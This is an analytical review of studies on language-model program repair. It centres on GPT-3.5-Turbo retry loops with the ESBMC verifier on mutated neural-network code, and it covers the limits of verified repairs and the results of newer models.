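After the single-attempt experiment, Charalambous and colleagues let GPT-3.5-Turbo try again whenever a patch failed. Their best success rate rose from about 18% to about 25%, and they advise stopping after three attempts. They credit the extra attempts and the record of earlier patches for the gain, but details in their appendix suggest that a lower temperature was the main cause.

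### The repair loop

The researchers ran this experiment with ESBMC-AI. Its loop works as follows:

1. ESBMC checks the program for memory faults.
2. If it finds none, the loop stops and the current code counts as repaired.
3. Otherwise, the tool sends the model the code and ESBMC's report.
4. The model returns a patch, which replaces the code it saw.
5. The loop returns to step 1, until a patch passes or the model has used all five attempts.

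(The algorithm printed in the paper tests a variable that it never defines, and it returns ESBMC's output instead of the repaired code. The steps above follow the paper's written description.)

Each attempt starts from the previous patch, not from the original program. If the first patch damages the line, the model has to undo that damage as well as fix the fault. The researchers tried three ways of showing the model what had happened so far:

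- With latest-only history, the model sees only the current code and ESBMC's report on it.
- With oldest-first history, it sees every earlier version and report in order, ending with the latest.
- With newest-first history, the order is reversed. The original code comes last, which the researchers hoped would keep the model from drifting away from it.

They combined these formats with five prompts and five temperatures (0.0, 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3), and ran all 75 combinations on the same 100 programs as before. Two of the prompts were the most successful from the single-attempt experiment. These are nearly identical, except that the code comes before ESBMC's output in the "code-first" prompt and after it in the "report-first" prompt. Two others were longer versions that told the model to prefer a one-line repair and to read ESBMC's error. The last was the older ESBMC-AI prompt.

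All the prompts used the one-line setting and the short violated-property report, because several rounds of long extracts or full counterexamples would not have fitted in the model's input.

### Where the extra repairs came from

The code-first and report-first prompts tied for the best results, both at temperature 0.0 with oldest-first history. They repaired the same programs with different patches.

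According to the appendix, the report-first prompt made all of its repairs on the first attempt. It therefore reached the top score without any help from retries. The same prompt had also produced the best single-attempt result, so the two runs are easy to compare:

| | Single-attempt experiment | Repair loop |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 100 | The same 100 |
| Attempt that produced the repairs | First | First |
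| Temperature | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| ESBMC's output | Full counterexample | Short report |
| Repaired | About 18% | About 25% |

Temperature is the most likely explanation. With oldest-first history, higher temperatures reduced the number of repairs on the first attempt and had little effect on later ones. This makes sense because a good patch for mutated code changes only a character or two, so random variation is more likely to spoil it than improve it. One passage in the appendix describes the opposite trend, but conflicts with the main text and is probably a mistake. The shorter report could also have helped, although the researchers had found no significant difference between the two kinds of output.

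Chance may also have contributed to the difference. In two separate samples of 100 programs, a gap of seven points would appear nearly a quarter of the time even if the true success rates were equal. Comparing the results program by program would be more informative, but the paper does not include that comparison. The 25% is also the best of 75 results, so it probably overstates what the same settings would achieve on new programs.

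Retries produced some repairs. The code-first prompt needed up to three attempts to match the report-first prompt's total. With latest-only history, second attempts yielded about as many repairs as first attempts, but the number dropped sharply on the third. One of the longer prompts apparently still yielded a few repairs on the fourth attempt, so three attempts is not a firm limit on useful retries.

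Still, the gain was small. If every program had an 18% chance of repair at each attempt, three attempts would fix 45% of them and five would fix 63%. The actual figure was much lower, which suggests that the model could repair some programs easily and others hardly ever. An obvious reason is the one-line setting, because another attempt does not reveal a mistake on a line that the model cannot see.

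Retries are more useful when a program has several faults, because fixing one can expose the next. Tihanyi and colleagues give the example of X = (A + B) × 1000, where the multiplication can still overflow after a patch fixes the addition. A second round raised their success rate on addition overflows from about 70% to 88%. The mutated neural network programs each contained only one planted mistake, so a repair was less likely to expose another fault.

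### Did the history help?

The results Charalambous and colleagues report do not establish their conclusion that the model benefits from seeing its past patches, oldest first. On the first attempt there are no past patches, so the three history formats should have performed about equally well, but they did not. At temperature 0.0, the code-first prompt repaired programs on its first attempt with oldest-first history and repaired none with latest-only history. Newest-first history produced no repairs with any prompt. A model's output varies little at this temperature, so something other than the history must have differed.

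A software bug is one possible explanation. On 29 April 2024, shortly before the paper came out, a developer of ESBMC-AI reported that latest-only history left out the code and ESBMC's output unless they were in the initial prompt. Nothing confirms that the bug affected the experiment, and latest-only history did work with some of the other prompts. With newest-first history, reversing the messages may have scrambled even the first request.

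*Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* tested the effect of past failures more carefully, using mathematical proofs. Its authors, Jack Li and Sophia Li, kept the failed proof fixed and varied how much of it and its error message the model saw. Each model had four independent tries at each problem:

| Shown besides the problem and an instruction to prove it | Solved by Qwen3.6-27B (of 167) | Solved by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B (of 137) |
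|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 34 |
| Its own failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Its failed proof and the error message | 40 | 12 |
| The error message alone | 41 | 30 |

Giving the models a failed proof made both perform worse, partly because they tended to copy it. Qwen reproduced its failed proof in 16.6% of its answers and DeepSeek-Prover in 60.8%. When the researchers substituted a failed proof of another theorem, the copying almost disappeared and performance recovered. The error message offset most of the harm in Qwen but not in DeepSeek-Prover.

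Over 64 attempts on a smaller set of problems, Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of runs when it saw its earlier failures and errors, and in 62.8% when it started afresh each time, but this difference was not statistically clear. The difference was clear for DeepSeek-Prover, which succeeded in 24.5% of runs when it saw its earlier failures and errors and in 75.3% when it started afresh.

These results may not carry over directly to program repair, because a model has to see the faulty code to repair it but can write a proof from scratch. They do show that the neural network study lacked a comparison with the same number of fresh attempts, each starting from the original faulty program.

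### What a verified repair proves

A verified repair is a patch after which the program compiles and ESBMC reports no memory fault. It can still be wrong. Take the four-weight loop with `i < 3` in place of the correct `i < 4`:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < 3; i++)
    sum += w[i] * x[i];
```

ESBMC can prove that this code is memory-safe for every input. But if the weights are 1, 1, 1 and −4 and every input is 1, the code computes a sum of 3 instead of −1. A controller that brakes whenever the sum is positive would then brake when it should not.

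Deleting the second line would also make the program pass verification, since a program that never reads the arrays cannot read past their ends. Some of the study's contextual repairs may have passed this way, because GPT-3.5-Turbo often dropped most of a long extract. The paper does not report whether the repaired versions still contained the faulty code.

*PatchIsland* (2026), which describes a system for repairing vulnerabilities, calls a patch "plausible" if it passes validation, but warns that such a patch may only suppress the symptom, for example by removing a critical function. Dantas and colleagues also acknowledge that a repair can pass ESBMC without being correct in every intended respect.

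The benchmark's original assertions, which Charalambous, Manino and Cordeiro had removed, could have caught some of these errors. For instance, a Hopfield network that skips a weight might no longer restore a corrupted pattern. But keeping the assertions would have helped only partly, because ESBMC can seldom prove or disprove such assertions for a whole network.

The researchers had planted the faults, so they had the original version of every program. They could have checked each repair with less effort by running the original and repaired programs on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. The loop above would fail that comparison on any input where the fourth product noticeably affects the sum.

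Comparing the text, as the study did, is less reliable, because a patch that changes nothing gets a perfect score. *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair* (2026) proposes a score that covers only the edited region and gives no credit for unchanged code, but presents it as a way to screen patches, not to measure their quality.

### How far the verifier looked

The guarantee also depends on whether ESBMC followed every loop to its end. ESBMC's *verification algorithms* page describes a check called the forward condition, which adds an assertion after each loop stating that no further iteration is possible. In the incremental mode that the neural network study used, a program passes verification only if these assertions hold.

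Tihanyi and colleagues used a much shallower check in their study of ordinary C programs. They set ESBMC to unroll each loop only once and switched off the assertions that would have shown whether the loop had finished. With these settings, ESBMC would check the four-weight loop only for `i = 0` and report no fault, even in the unrepaired code. The 78% success rate on ordinary C code was therefore measured with a weaker automatic check than the 18% and 25% rates for neural network code.

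Human review made up for some of this weakness. For overflows in `scanf`, the reviewers found that all 160 patches that passed ESBMC were correct and left the program's behaviour unchanged. The researchers also compared each program's cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of independent paths through the code, before and after the repair. For `fscanf` overflows the average rose from 4.61 to 5.62, which fits the usual repair of adding one `if` statement. A much larger change could reveal a bad patch, but changing `i < 4` to `i < 3` does not alter the complexity, so a reviewer has to read the code to notice it.

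### Checking what the program computes

Another option is to write down what the code should compute and have a prover check that as well. Huang, Mustafin and colleagues tested this approach in *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025). They gave 25 programmers up to two hours to repair nine faulty programs in Eiffel, a language in which programs can include contracts that state what must be true before and after each routine runs. The tool AutoProof then tried to prove that each repaired program met its contracts. For the four-weight loop, a contract could require the result to equal the sum of all four products, and the version that stops early would fail.

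The researchers randomly assigned the programmers to work with or without GPT-4o mini. Ten with the model and 15 without it completed the experiment. Those without it did as well or better on most measures, and nobody with the model solved the hardest task. Some programmers got stuck in what the researchers call a "hallucination loop", in which the model suggested a plausible but wrong fix and they kept adjusting it without success. Novices did seem to benefit from the model on simple bugs.

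The groups were too small for firm conclusions, and all four people who dropped out had been assigned to use the model. A proof shows only that code meets its contract, and in one task the contract itself was wrong because it allowed a clock's hour to be 24.

Writing contracts takes work, and some researchers now ask language models to do it. Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Enhancing Program Repair with Specification Guidance and Intermediate Behavioral Signals*, introduce SpecTune, which has a model propose conditions that should hold at points inside a program. It then runs the program's tests and computes two numbers for each condition:

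- α is the share of passing tests that satisfy the condition when they reach that point.
- β is the share of failing tests that satisfy it when they reach that point.

SpecTune keeps a condition only if α is high and β is low. A low α suggests the condition is wrong, while a high β means it does little to expose the bug. The remaining conditions help the model find where the program first goes wrong, but they do not prove that the final repair is correct, since SpecTune checks them only on the available tests.

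### What newer models can do

Current models don't have several of GPT-3.5-Turbo's limits. They accept far more than 16,000 tokens and can repair and return whole files. In *Detect–Repair–Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026), ChatGPT-5 and GLM-5 made most files secure and functionally correct in a single pass. A study using these models would have little reason to show them only one line.

Success rates have risen too. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* describes tests on 56 vulnerabilities in C, C++ and C# code that ChatGPT had written for real developers. The researchers judged the repairs by reading them and scanning the code again. In October 2024, GPT-4o found and repaired about half of the vulnerabilities. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 repaired 42, GPT-5 repaired 44 and Claude Opus 4.1 repaired 43 (75% to 79%). These were mostly short snippets with ordinary vulnerabilities, so the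 rates do not predict how well the models would repair mutated neural network code.

Newer models can still write patches that can't be applied to the code, but showing them the error message fixes most of these failures. In *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026), only 62.5% of patches from eight models could be applied at first, often because they contained the wrong line ranges or surrounding lines. When the models received the patching tool's error, the share rose to 96.1%.

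The advice to stop after three attempts does not hold for every model either. *A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building* (2026) found that GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-max gained more from their third round of feedback than from their second, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3 improved only slightly across all rounds. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) found that repeated repair fixed more vulnerabilities than a single pass. Most of the remaining failures came from changing the wrong part of the code.

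A verifier's output can help with that problem. In *Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs* (2026), a language model could not repair a planted bug in a processor design until it received an assertion that a model checker had shown to fail. It then found and fixed the bug without being told its location. This is only one example, but Charalambous and colleagues had hoped ESBMC's reports would help in much the same way.

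Language models still have difficulty repairing some kinds of program. *Hype Meets Reality* (2026) tested models on 19 faulty control systems built in Simulink, an engineering tool that represents programs as diagrams. GPT-5.5 produced valid repairs for four of them, while FlowRepair, a specialised repair tool, produced valid repairs for 16. GPT-5.4-mini produced patches that passed the tests for six systems, but a valid repair for only four of those.

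*Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) found the same gap in LLVM, a widely used compiler framework. An LLVM developer reviewed every patch that passed the tests and rejected some, including patches that changed the right part of the code. Valid repairs were generally rarer for bugs that make the compiler silently produce wrong code than for bugs that make it crash.
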